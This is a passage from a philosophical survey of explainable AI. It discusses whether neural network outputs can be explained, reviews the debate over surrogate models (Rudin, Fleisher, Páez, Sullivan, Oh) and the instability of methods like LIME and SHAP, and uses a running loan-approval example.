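This gives surrogates a legitimate place in a theory of explanation, but it raises a problem because surrogates can be false. The surrogate "approve applicants with at most two loans" gives the right verdict on the woman with one year in her job, whether she has two loans or three. But it is false as a general premise, because the network refuses someone who has two loans and has just started a new job. By the standard that Erasmus and colleagues use, a deduction from a false law does not explain anything, although they say that an interpretation produces another explanation. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez likewise argues that anyone who insists that explanations be true cannot use a surrogate as a template for explaining single predictions,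 because the surrogate is false.

Some short accounts of a network are true, however. The rule about two loans, for example, is exactly right for applicants who have been in their jobs for exactly one year. Mattioli and colleagues describe a branch of XAI that looks for such statements. An "abductive explanation" is a minimal set of facts about an input that is enough to guarantee the network's output. Suppose that the bank's form allows at most six loans. For an applicant with five years in her job and three loans, "five years in the job" is an abductive explanation, since the network approves everyone with five years and up to six loans. For the woman with one year and two loans, neither fact is enough alone, so her explanation needs both. Such guarantees become harder to prove as networks grow, and even a minimal set may be too long to be useful. But a short one, where it can be found,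 is both true and easy to understand, which the 2019 argument seemed to rule out.

### Prasetya on unification

Whether the indefeasibility thesis holds depends on which accounts of explanation one considers. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts it for the four accounts above but points out that a fifth, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, gives a different result. According to Kitcher, scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws are the standard example. Physicists can derive the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the tides from the same few formulas by filling in different masses, positions and velocities.

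Kitcher judged a set of argument patterns by how many phenomena it covers, how few patterns it needs, and how strictly the patterns limit what may be filled in. The last condition rules out unifying everything with an empty form such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". Prasetya thinks that the mammogram classifier does well on strictness, since only numbers from an image can go into its first layer. He thinks it does badly on the other two conditions, because it classifies only breast tissue and a derivation of its outputs needs an enormous number of premises about weights. He concludes that networks are unexplainable in Kitcher's sense, and that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable.

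Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, like this framing but reject the conclusion. They argue that Kitcher's explanations are deductions, and that Prasetya has already granted that a deduction remains a deduction when it becomes more complex. A complicated derivation may belong to a less unified set, and so contribute less to understanding, but it is still an explanation. They add that unification is a virtue of theories, and that AI research has some unification. Engineers use the same architecture for many tasks and the same training method for many networks, and the technique of fitting a decision tree to a network works on many networks.

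Their first reply makes Kitcher's theory much weaker. Kitcher counted a derivation as an explanation only if it belonged to the set that unifies best, which is how he excluded the hexed salt example. If any deduction from a somewhat unified set counts as an explanation, the theory no longer excludes that example.

A better reply would question how Prasetya counts premises. He treats the masses of the planets as numbers to fill in, but the weights of a network as separate premises. Every neuron in the loan network follows the same pattern of calculation. If the weights are also numbers to fill in, a very small set of patterns covers every network of this type. Networks would then be well unified, although nobody would understand the mammogram classifier any better. This suggests that Kitcher's theory cannot settle the matter until someone decides what counts as part of the pattern.

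Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher attribute the problem with complexity to the limits of the reader's mind. Prasetya argues that on Kitcher's view there is also an objective kind of understanding, which comes from organizing beliefs efficiently, so a billion separate premises would be a defect even for a reader who never got tired. Strevens could similarly say that if a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference, a list of every weight is a poor explanation whoever reads it.

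### Páez on laws and hidden parameters

In *Axe the X in XAI*, written for a volume on the philosophy of machine learning, Páez replies that the thesis of Erasmus and his co-authors is either trivial or false. If "explanation" means whatever produces an output, whether or not anyone knows what that is, then every output trivially has one. If it means a true description that somebody can give, Páez denies that one is always available. Erasmus and his co-authors had already said that they meant descriptions, so only the second objection matters.

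Páez first objects that the deductive account needs laws and a network contains none. Hempel required laws to be general and did not count a finite list of particular facts as a law. Páez says that a description of a network is just such a list, with one fact for each weight. But earlier in the chapter he compares a trained network to a law of nature, because it covers infinitely many input-output pairs. He needs that comparison to show that the four accounts, which explain individual facts, cannot explain a network as a whole. If a network is too general for these accounts to explain, it is hard to see why it is not general enough to explain its own outputs.

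His opponents could avoid the objection by treating the weights as particular facts rather than laws. The general premise would then be that any system that correctly computes a certain formula gives that formula's arithmetical result. The particular facts would be that this network has these weights and this applicant has these data. The verdict would still follow, but the general premise would be mathematical, so the argument would not be quite the kind Hempel had in mind.

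Páez also appeals to the identifiability problem. He quotes a textbook definition, by which a model is identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. The loan network is not identifiable. Doubling every number inside the brackets of h₁ and changing h₁'s weight in the output from 2 to 1 would leave all the outputs the same, so no number of loan decisions could reveal which version the bank had.

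The bank can still check its own file to see which version it uses, and for many purposes an outsider does not need to know. Under both versions, the bank approves applicants whose loans exceed their years in the job by no more than one, so this explanation is true whichever version it uses.

The problem concerns two versions of a network that agree on every input and differ only in how they arrive at the result. Páez introduces it by saying that deep networks have very many solutions of similar accuracy, but that is a different matter. Two networks with similar accuracy may refuse different people, so anyone who can run both can tell them apart.

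Páez's remarks about chance are also difficult to reconcile. He rejects inductive-statistical explanations based on a network's parameters because he denies that a trained network behaves randomly. Yet earlier in the paper, while arguing against the deductive account, he says there is no guarantee that a bank's system will give the same predictions for the same inputs. The loan network always gives 0.5 for one year and two loans. Some systems add chance at the end, as when a chatbot picks its next word at random from a list of likely ones, but the network normally calculates the probabilities of those words without any randomness.

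His remaining point is that weights cannot be interpreted in terms of the original inputs. In a linear system, he says, each input has its own effect, while in a network the effect of one input depends on all the others. In the loan network, for example, a third loan changes the verdict from approval to rejection for the applicant with one year in her job, but does not change it for someone with five years. One sentence can still describe both cases, so nonlinearity alone does not prevent a true and understandable account, although nonlinearity and size together may.

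### Páez on statistics and causes

The inductive-statistical account fares worse. Hempel designed it to explain individual events by showing that they were to be expected. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why the classifier is accurate, and say that details of the training process will serve as statistical laws. Páez objects that they never state these laws. If the law is only that the classifier usually recognizes dense tissue, it restates the test results and does not explain how the network reached a particular classification. Páez seems right, because the 87 percent agreement with experts needs explaining, and calling the classifier reliable does not explain it.

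Páez argues that neither of the two causal accounts applies to neural networks. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account was meant for physical processes, such as a moving particle that carries energy from place to place. A neural network passes a series of numbers through its layers, and Páez considers talk of signals passing between neurons only an analogy with biology. The computer does have real electrical processes, but he says that nobody could match them to the mathematical operations in the hidden layers, and that different runs of an algorithm may use different physical parts of the machine. In his view, the new mechanist account fails because a network contains no genuine mechanism.

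He is right about the abstract function, but the bank refused the applicant by running a program on a computer, and someone who altered a stored weight before the run could have changed the letter that the applicant received. Engineers design chips so that particular electrical states stand for particular numbers, so matching the states to the numbers is laborious but possible. The next run may use other circuits, but that shows only that the same calculation can happen in several ways, not that this run had no causes.

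Erasmus and colleagues prefer not to extend their explanations down to the circuits. A mechanistic explanation stops at the level that people in the field can take for granted, which for most questions about a classifier is that of neurons and layers. Other researchers have taken the comparison with biology further, and *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using discovery strategies from the life sciences to find out how networks are organized.

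### What-if explanations

Páez wonders why Erasmus and his co-authors did not use James Woodward's theory, which seems better suited to software. Woodward holds that an explanation shows how the thing explained would have been different if other things had been different. Erasmus and colleagues set the theory aside because Woodward also wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying than those of the older accounts, and they do not think these qualities determine whether something is explainable. But they could have adopted his central idea without weakening their thesis, because the loan network's formulas show what the output would be for any values of years and loans, and the formulas of a network with a billion weights would do the same for its inputs.

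In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) counts two earlier proposals as versions of Woodward's approach. David Watson and Luciano Floridi described an "explanation game" in 2021. As Erasmus and colleagues summarize it, the game scores a proposed explanation on its accuracy, its relevance to the output and its simplicity for the recipient, with the aim of finding the best balance. Complexity therefore counts directly against an explanation, although Erasmus and colleagues would say that the game scores interpretations rather than explanations.

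The other proposal is Buijsman's own, from 2022. Páez quotes him as saying that a counterfactual "is only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". In the loan network example, the woman with one year in her job learns that the bank would have refused her if she had had three loans. She might wrongly conclude that the bank refuses everyone with three loans, and advise a colleague with five years in her job not to apply. If she instead learned the rule about the difference between loans and years, she could work out the same fact about her own case without being misled about her colleague's.

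Páez objects that the usual counterfactual methods change one input and hold the others fixed, as though the inputs did not affect one another. Without laws or a causal model, he says, people can learn from a method how to change an output but not why it changes.

Buijsman gives a reason to think that this requirement is too strict for questions about the network itself. Roughly, Woodward requires an intervention to fix a variable's value regardless of what normally determines it, and to affect the outcome only through that variable. Someone who changes the number of loans on an application from 2 to 3 meets both conditions. The number no longer depends on anything in the applicant's life, and the change can reach the output only through the network's formulas. A causal model becomes necessary when the applicant wants advice. If she stays in her job for another year, she may also take out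 or repay loans, and she cannot learn from the network which she will do. Páez's objection is therefore good against using counterfactuals as advice, but much weaker against using them to explain what the network did.

The what-if approach also works better than the inductive-statistical account for questions about accuracy. Buijsman mentions face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data of mainly lighter-skinned faces, and the gap shrank significantly when developers made the data more representative. This explains the difference in accuracy by showing what would change it, without tracing the network's weights.

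### Networks as mathematics

Although his approach comes from a theory of causes, Buijsman agrees with Páez that, strictly speaking, a network contains no causes. A trained network approximates a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. If a faulty chip makes one computer give the wrong answer, people say the computer has malfunctioned, not that the program has changed. An output can still depend on an input without being caused by it. He concludes that explanations of machine learning systems are closer to mathematical than to causal explanations, and that failing to find laws or causes in a network is no reason to stop explaining it.

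This raises a problem about the direction of explanation that the deductive account never solved. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The same problem arises with the loan network, whose output falls steadily as loans increase relative to years in the job. If we know that the output was 0.5 and that the applicant had been in her job for one year, we can deduce that she had two loans. This deduction uses the same formulas as before and is just as valid, but the bank's score does not explain why she has two loans.

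Some philosophers have argued that mathematical explanations run from input to output because an input fixes the output, while an output could come from many inputs. Buijsman follows the philosopher Marc Lange in doubting this, since the ambiguity tends to disappear once one knows the details, such as how long the applicant in the loan example has been in her job. Buijsman instead bases the direction on the order in which a program runs. Any computer that runs the network must have the inputs before it can calculate the output, so changing an input affects the output, but overwriting the output does not change the input.

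The solution is plausible, but it reintroduces causation. The order of execution is an order in time on actual machines, where Buijsman says we can rely on the direction of causation. His disagreement with Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher is therefore rather small. They describe the running program as a causal process, while he describes the function as mathematics that gets its direction from that program.

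His approach adds more when the thing to be explained is a fact about many networks. One of his examples is a theorem about fairness. Suppose that a test for carriers of a disease should meet three conditions for men and women. It should flag the same share of each group, recognize the same share of the carriers in each, and clear the same share of the non-carriers in each. If p is the share of carriers in a group, t the share of carriers whom the test flags and f the share of non-carriers whom it flags by mistake, then

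share flagged = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If half of the women and a fifth of the men are carriers, and a test flags 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of non-carriers in both groups, it flags 50 percent of the women and 32 percent of the men. If both rates must stay the same across the groups, the test can flag equal shares of women and men only by flagging carriers and non-carriers equally often, which would make it worthless.

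This explains why every useful classifier fails one of the conditions when the groups differ, and Buijsman calls it an explanation by constraint. It is true, takes one line, and applies equally to the loan network and to a network with a trillion weights. So a true explanation of something about a complex system can be short. But because the constraint applies to all classifiers, it cannot explain why a particular network flagged a particular woman. The explanation also describes no procedure, so order of execution cannot give it a direction. Buijsman accepts that the two kinds of explanation may get their direction from different places.

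### Explanations that could fail a test

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more concerned with how to tell whether an explanation is correct than with what type it is. They think that the outputs of XAI methods are rarely explanations in themselves, but that scientists can use them to form explanatory hypotheses. They ask that these hypotheses, like others in science, make predictions that could turn out wrong.

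Their historical example is scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. The cure then failed repeatedly for more than a hundred years because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the cure much less effective. Only the discovery of vitamin C explained both the cure and the failures. The earlier idea that citrus juice prevents scurvy had fitted the early evidence well, but it failed when tested with boiled juice.

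To say when evidence favours one explanation over another, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis H and new evidence E, with earlier evidence taken as given, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of H if E turns out to be true. The measure is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E. In a good test, the two rival hypotheses have values near 1 and −1.

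An auditor could use this on the loan network without seeing its weights. She has noticed that the bank approved a woman with one year and two loans but would have refused the same woman with three loans. Either the network compares loans with years, or it refuses anyone with more than two loans. Both hypotheses fit the evidence so far, so she submits an invented applicant with two years and three loans. The first hypothesis predicts approval and the second predicts refusal. If she initially considers them equally likely, and allows a 5 percent chance that either one's prediction is wrong, the explanatory power of the first hypothesis for an approval is 0.9 and that of the second is −0.9. The network outputs 0.5 and approves the applicant, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 95 percent.

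Boge and Mosig apply their demand above all to claims about the world. If an XAI method highlights a feature in images of tumours, researchers need new experiments to find out whether the feature is related to the disease, because the network's success on similar images does not show that it is. Claims about the network are much easier to test, since each test takes a single run. These tests are especially useful for short explanations, which are the most likely to be wrong. A complete derivation hardly needs them, because anyone can check its arithmetic.

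Still, the auditor's test can only separate hypotheses that predict different verdicts. Even if she confirmed the rule about loans and years a thousand times, the bank could be running the two-neuron network, an equivalent network with different weights, or a table of answers that somebody typed in.

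## Whether a surrogate model is an idealization or a false account, since 2022

The bank in the last example does not need its network, because a one-line rule that approves anyone whose loans exceed her years in the job by no more than one gives the same verdict on every applicant. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, turned this kind of observation into a general objection to explaining black boxes. If an explanation were completely faithful to a black box, people could use the explanation instead. So an explanation that has to accompany a black box must be wrong about it somewhere. The paper came out in a journal in 2019, and much of the later debate responds to it.

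Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with its target, a black box, in 90 percent of cases. Because the surrogate is wrong in the other 10 percent, she concludes that nobody can trust its explanations or the black box itself. Her argument is weaker than it seems, because anyone who has both models can run them on the same case and disregard the surrogate when the results differ, and because a poor explanation of a system is not evidence that the system works badly. But comparing results cannot reveal when a surrogate reaches the right result for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

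Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Suppose its scores fall steeply with age among the young and slowly after that. A linear model cannot fit that curve using age alone, and race, which is correlated with age in the data, can make up some of the difference. The linear model would then depend on race even if COMPAS did not. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

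She advises using models that people can read in the first place. She thinks these are often no less accurate than other models when the data has meaningful features, such as ages and debts, though many developers assume otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

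COMPAS needs more than 130 factors for each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of the surveys will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a list of three rules predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

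Rudin had never come across a serious decision that required a black box, though she allowed that some might. She also saw that companies have little reason to sell a rule that anyone could copy. A defendant who receives a COMPAS score cannot replace COMPAS with three rules, so he still needs to know what anyone can truthfully tell him about it.

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against what he calls the rationalization objection. He finds it in Rudin and in a 2021 article by Babic and colleagues, who wrote that explanations made after the fact give people only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand a black box better. He sets out the objection as follows:

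1. The models that XAI methods produce do not compute the same function as the black box.
2. They are imperfectly faithful to it.
3. If both of these things are true of a model, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that XAI explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts the first premise, accepts the second for the reason Rudin gave, and rejects the third.

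He adapts his definition of understanding mainly from Potochnik. A person understands why something is so if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about relevant causal patterns. To grasp it, she must accept that information and be able to exploit and manipulate it. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when someone intervenes on another, and it may have exceptions. For example, an applicant would understand why a bank refused her application if she accepted that its system tends to refuse people with large debts and could work out what would happen if she paid hers off.

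Fleisher offers this only as a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand. Unlike Páez in 2019, he keeps the word "explanation", because he thinks of explaining as communicating such patterns to a particular audience.

Scientists often learn about causal patterns from models that are badly wrong about other things. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will give some of the blood it drank to one that has not. Biologists used a game in which two players meet repeatedly to explain how this habit could evolve. In each round a player does better by not helping, but two players who help each other do better in the long run than two who never do. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. Chance and sexual reproduction affect which traits spread, but including them would make it harder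 to see the long-term benefit of sharing.

Fleisher argues that LIME's models are idealized in the same way. They are simple enough for a person to work through on paper. They also show which factors make no difference, which he calls flagging. When LIME greys out everything in a picture except a cat's face, it represents the influence of the rest as zero, much as the ideal gas model sets the forces between molecules to zero. LIME's models also focus on one pattern and neglect others. LIME mostly tests small changes to a loan application, so it may give no weight to a fact that would matter only if it changed by a large amount. Fleisher thinks this suits applicants, who can make small changes more easily.

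He admits that simplicity is weak evidence, since anyone can make up a simple model that is plainly false. Flagging and focusing are also harder to combine than he allows. Suppose an applicant's debts lowered her score by 0.30, her income by 0.25 and her address by 0.20. If the analyst has limited LIME to two facts, her address gets no weight. A physicist who sees the forces between molecules set to zero knows that real molecules attract one another, and can look up how much the attraction matters. But the applicant can't tell whether a zero in LIME's output means that a fact is irrelevant or that it ranked third, so she will probably conclude that her address made no difference.

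Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that simplified models can in principle provide some understanding, but in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation* they raise a more general version of this difficulty. Physicists and economists choose what to leave out of their models, so they have a reasonable idea of how much it matters. But we don't know how neural networks transform their inputs, so we cannot say how a surrogate simplifies them or when the things it ignores might become important.

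Fleisher replies to such doubts that scientists are in much the same position. They can learn about the evolution of bats or the behaviour of subatomic particles only through models, and they judge these models by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. In one respect the builder of a surrogate is better off than the biologist, who cannot rerun the evolution of vampire bats. She can let LIME use a third fact, or change the address on the application and run the bank's system again, and so discover which inputs her surrogate wrongly ignores. The objection is much stronger against claims about what happens inside the network, which a LIME model does not describe.

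Fleisher claims only that surrogates should not be rejected in principle just because they are false, not that every surrogate provides understanding. He also holds that a bank owes a rejected applicant the reasons that justify its decision, and fails her if it cites her income when something else drove the decision. He concedes that different XAI methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses of them may still be rare. In the announcement of a later talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), he called such disagreement one of the biggest problems for XAI.

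### Toy surrogate models

In his 2024 paper, Páez denies that the simplest surrogates are idealizations in either of the usual senses. He calls them toy surrogate models, after the very simple models, such as Boyle's law, that scientists use to get a basic grasp of a phenomenon. A toy surrogate is about another model, whereas Boyle's law is about gases, just as a full theory of gases is.

Scientists use Galilean idealizations when they cannot yet do the calculations for an accurate model, and they expect to remove the distortions as computers and mathematics improve. A toy surrogate also makes a system more manageable, but the accurate calculation already exists, since the bank's computer performs it for every applicant. Removing all of the surrogate's distortions would leave an analyst with the black box she set out to explain. Rudin used almost the same point to argue that explanations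 must be wrong, while Páez concludes from it only that surrogates are not Galilean.

An Aristotelian idealization strips away everything except the true causes that make a difference. Strevens's account is of this type. Páez thinks the Rashomon effect rules out treating toy surrogates as idealizations of this kind. The methods that produce them can return many equally accurate models that use different features, whereas a factor either makes a difference to a phenomenon or does not. He adds that there is no known ground truth against which surrogates can be judged.

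The Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally faithful surrogates, shows only that high fidelity is poor evidence of having found the factors that matter. The income rule and the debt rule from the earlier loan example are equally faithful, but anyone who can run the black box can find out whether debts affect its decisions. Each rule fails Strevens's test because it leaves out something that makes a difference, and it would fail even if the other rule did not exist. A longer surrogate might pass.

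Páez concludes that we have to consider the users of surrogates to explain why surrogates are useful. Following the philosophers Boon and Knuuttila, he calls surrogates "epistemic tools". Engineers leave out even variables they know about and could calculate when a model is accurate enough for the job without them. Similarly, a developer may give a doctor a very short decision tree because the doctor needs no more. The tree represents the network because the developer intends the doctor to use it that way. Páez recognizes that this intention does not make the tree informative, and says that the tree is valuable because it helps people use and manipulate the black box successfully.

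But the earlier case of the woman who read only the income rule shows that success depends on getting some things right. Páez quotes the view that understanding is an ability to draw correct what-if inferences, and a correct inference has a true conclusion. His position is therefore closer to Fleisher's than it first appears. Both allow a surrogate to be false about how the network works but require it to be right about what would change the output.

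### Rules that need no black box

Páez illustrates toy surrogates with three examples. One is the diabetes tree described earlier, which its developers extracted from a black box. The other two are sets of rules that researchers fitted directly to data.

Letham and colleagues (2015) wanted a model that doctors could use as easily as the scoring systems they already had. Their algorithm searched medical data for if-then associations and arranged a few of them in a list. The lists predicted strokes about as well as a support vector machine, a common type of opaque classifier, and not substantially worse than a random forest or a logistic regression trained on the same data.

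Jung and colleagues (2017) studied decisions about whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Their method selects a few features, fits a logistic regression to them, then rescales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers. For example, weights of 1.47 for an earlier failure to appear in court and 0.71 for being young would become 3 points and 1 point if the larger weight were rescaled to 3. A judge can add up the points in her head. In a data set of 165,000 cases, rules that used only age and earlier failures to appear did as well as random forests that used 64 features. The method was also competitive with opaque models in 22 other domains.

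Neither study had a target model, and two equally accurate models can still disagree. If a checklist and a forest each misjudge 200 of 1,000 defendants, they may misjudge entirely different people, in which case they disagree about 400. A court can therefore learn little from the checklist about how the forest works, but the checklist's equal accuracy is a good reason not to use the forest. The two studies support Rudin's advice much better than they support the use of surrogates.

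Páez's quotation about the Rashomon effect also comes from Letham and colleagues, who wrote that "we cannot expect uniqueness" from interpretable models. They meant models of the data, so the remark does not show that one network has many equally good surrogates. The remark even supports Rudin's position, because the more good models a task has, the more likely it is that one of them is short.

The diabetes tree is a better case for surrogates, since the forest predicted the disease better than simple models that the researchers trained directly. Fleisher adds that many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks in tasks such as translation and image recognition, where Rudin's rule lists have no obvious counterpart. But the extracted tree also beat other simple models, as TREPAN's trees usually had two decades earlier. A hospital could make its predictions with such a tree instead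 of the forest. The predictions would be less accurate, but the tree would show exactly how the hospital classified each patient.

### Sullivan's test for idealizations

Even if some false models provide understanding, users need to know which ones do. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a framework for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law is also false, so the problem with the Dutch model can't be just that it was false.

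The framework has five parts. The last column applies them to the income rule, supposing that a bank gives it to an applicant with a high income and high debts:

| Part | What it covers | The income rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the idealization is for | To show her how to get the loan |
| Idealization practice | The type of idealization, its methods and their justification | Keep only what makes a difference |
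| Ideals | The values behind the practice | Simplicity, and no distortion of anything that matters |
| Rules | A way to measure whether the model meets the ideals | Changing an omitted fact should not change the verdict |
| User-facing explanation | What the user sees | "We approve people with high incomes" |

The rule fails because the bank would lend to her if she had low debts. It would do better if its purpose were to estimate total approvals, since it predicts 600 per 1,000 applicants and the black box approves 550.

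Sullivan takes the second, third and fourth parts from work on idealization in the natural sciences. She tests XAI methods against Strevens's account, which she calls minimalist because it allows scientists to distort only what makes no difference. The ideal gas law passes this test. Physicists can correct it as precisely as they like with the virial equation, which adds a series of terms:

PV/(nRT) = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

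B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. Physicists can use the equation to check that the corrections hardly matter in a thin gas, like the carbon dioxide at 24.9 litres described earlier. Sullivan argues that the simple law is still worth keeping for such a gas because it separates what matters from what does not.

An analyst can run a similar check by adding tests to a short surrogate, but she has to consider more than its fidelity. The rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" has one more test than the income rule and the same 85 percent fidelity, but it implies that the woman with high debts would gain by paying them off. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best feature importance method, which scores how much each input contributed, coincidentally also reached only about 85 percent agreement with its black box, and LIME often did worse.

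She concludes that leading feature importance methods and counterfactual explanations are both subject to idealization failure. This counts against Fleisher, whom she reads as defending LIME as a minimalist idealization. But her analysis is qualitative and relies on one theory of idealization, though she also suggests remedies and considers other theories. Potochnik's standard, for instance, is more permissive, as the model of the bats illustrates, so a method could fail Strevens's test and pass Potochnik's.

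An explanation can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes unintentional from intentional deception in XAI, and attributes deceptive explanations to technical limits, cognitive biases and organizations' priorities as well as malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that even output that follows best practice in XAI can deceive people, because people overtrust explanations and rely too much on systems that seem transparent. The researchers demonstrate the problem in a user study.

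*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of systems that identify fake reviews, criticizes both faithful explanations, which users may find opaque or arbitrary, and the explanations users find useful, which may have little to do with what the model did. Sullivan's framework can at least make the choice between them explicit, because it starts with the purpose of an explanation.

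### Instability and manipulation

Most of the experiments behind these criticisms date from 2018 to 2021. In one that Páez cites, Kindermans and colleagues (2019) added a constant to the input data, a common step in preparing data. The model performed exactly as well as before, but many explanation methods gave incorrect results.

A method that explains a model by multiplying each input by its weight can rank the inputs differently even when the model's scores stay the same. Suppose a bank scores applicants by the formula 2 × income − 4 × debts, with both amounts in tens of thousands. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000 gets 6 − 4 = 2. The method assigns 6 to her income and −4 to her debts, so her income looks more important. If the bank adds 10 to both inputs and compensates by adding 20 to the formula, her score is 26 − 44 + 20, which is still 2. But the method now assigns 26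 to her income and −44 to her debts, so her debts look more important.

Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) changed inputs in ways that people could not perceive. The model's labels stayed the same, but feature importance methods produced very different explanations for the original and altered inputs.

An explanation can be unstable in this way and still be correct. For example, a network might output the larger of two numbers. For the inputs 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change to the first number changes the output, but a tiny change to the second does not. For 0.99 and 1.00, the reverse is true. A saliency method that highlights the first number in one case and the second in the other is right both times. However, the user learns little from either result about how the network treats inputs of this kind, and an applicant who relied on one of them could easily draw the wrong general conclusion.

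Deliberate manipulation is more worrying. Slack and colleagues (2020) made both LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to a classification. Methods that test a system on altered copies of an input are vulnerable because the copies may not look like real cases. A dishonest bank could judge realistic applications by address and odd-looking ones by income. LIME would then mostly sample decisions based on income, and the address would seem irrelevant. Slack and colleagues (2021) found that counterfactual methods can be manipulated too, because a small change to the data can lead the search to a very different alternative case.

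Páez uses these results to argue that local methods need at least the support of global surrogates. But the dishonest bank's trick could also work on a tree fitted partly to artificial cases, as TREPAN's trees are. Páez also acknowledges that decision trees are very sensitive to small changes in the training data, because a different test near the top changes everything below it.

### Truth within limits

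Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) later found that many of the popular methods do no better than random attribution, although methods designed for a specific task can be reliable. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports this result but still defends explanations made after the fact, at least for models that scientists train to study nature. The defence excludes methods that do no better than chance.

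Oh's standard is "bounded factivity", which he defines as "truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications". It requires researchers to say where an explanation departs from the model and to test the explanation against evidence. The credit tree described earlier, with a note about its overall fidelity, would meet only part of this standard.

In reply to critics such as Rudin, Oh compares networks with human experts. Studies of expertise suggest that experts' explanations are partly reconstructions, since the reasoning they report often differs from what they pay attention to. People trust experts anyway because their judgments have been reliable. But a good record supports only their judgments, and a surrogate is like an expert's explanation. If a chess master's account of how he found a move is a reconstruction, we have good reason to play the move but little reason to believe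 the account.

Oh also argues that readable models of the world are simplifications too, so anyone who accepts them should accept simplified models of a network. This is a fair point about scientific research, where both kinds of model have to be tested against further evidence. It works less well for the decisions Rudin had in mind. If a court used her three rules, it might predict arrests badly, but it would know exactly why the rules flagged a particular defendant. A surrogate for COMPAS could predict arrests badly and also give the wrong reason why COMPAS flagged the defendant.

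### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, start from the problem that usually nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's output. They borrow an idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses agree, no single weakness is likely to explain the agreement.

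They propose two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same aim to give the same explanation of the same output, and different explanations of different outputs. Explanation method robustness applies to a single method. If z₁ and z₂ are two inputs with their outputs, and X(z₁) and X(z₂) are the method's explanations, then

- if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
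- if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Here d′ measures how different the cases are, d measures how different the explanations are, and the other symbols are tolerances that depend on the context. Roughly, similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second condition, since one explanation can sometimes be right for two quite different cases.

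They show that earlier results violate the conditions, but report no new experiments. The experiment with the added constant breaks the first condition. An example of Rudin's breaks the second, because its saliency maps looked much the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". In another study, saliency maps for trained networks looked very similar to maps for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. LIME and SHAP often disagree. A comparison of many methods found none that fully met the first condition, though methods that use a network's gradients came closer than those that treat it as a black box.

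Schuster and Boge regard both criteria as necessary for trust, but neither as proof that an explanation is correct. The first criterion is too strict even as a necessary condition for truth. A network that outputs the larger of two numbers switches abruptly from one to the other, so a correct method has to give very different explanations for nearly identical inputs. It makes more sense to use the criterion to test whether people can safely generalize from an explanation.

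Requiring agreement would have helped in the loan example, because the bank could have seen from the conflict between the income rule and the debt rule that neither was a complete explanation. But agreement is good evidence only if the methods have different weaknesses. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of an input, and Slack and colleagues got both to produce misleading explanations, so the two methods could still mislead an auditor about the dishonest bank even if they agreed. She would learn more by submitting pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the address.

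## How much understanding surrogate models give, and to whom

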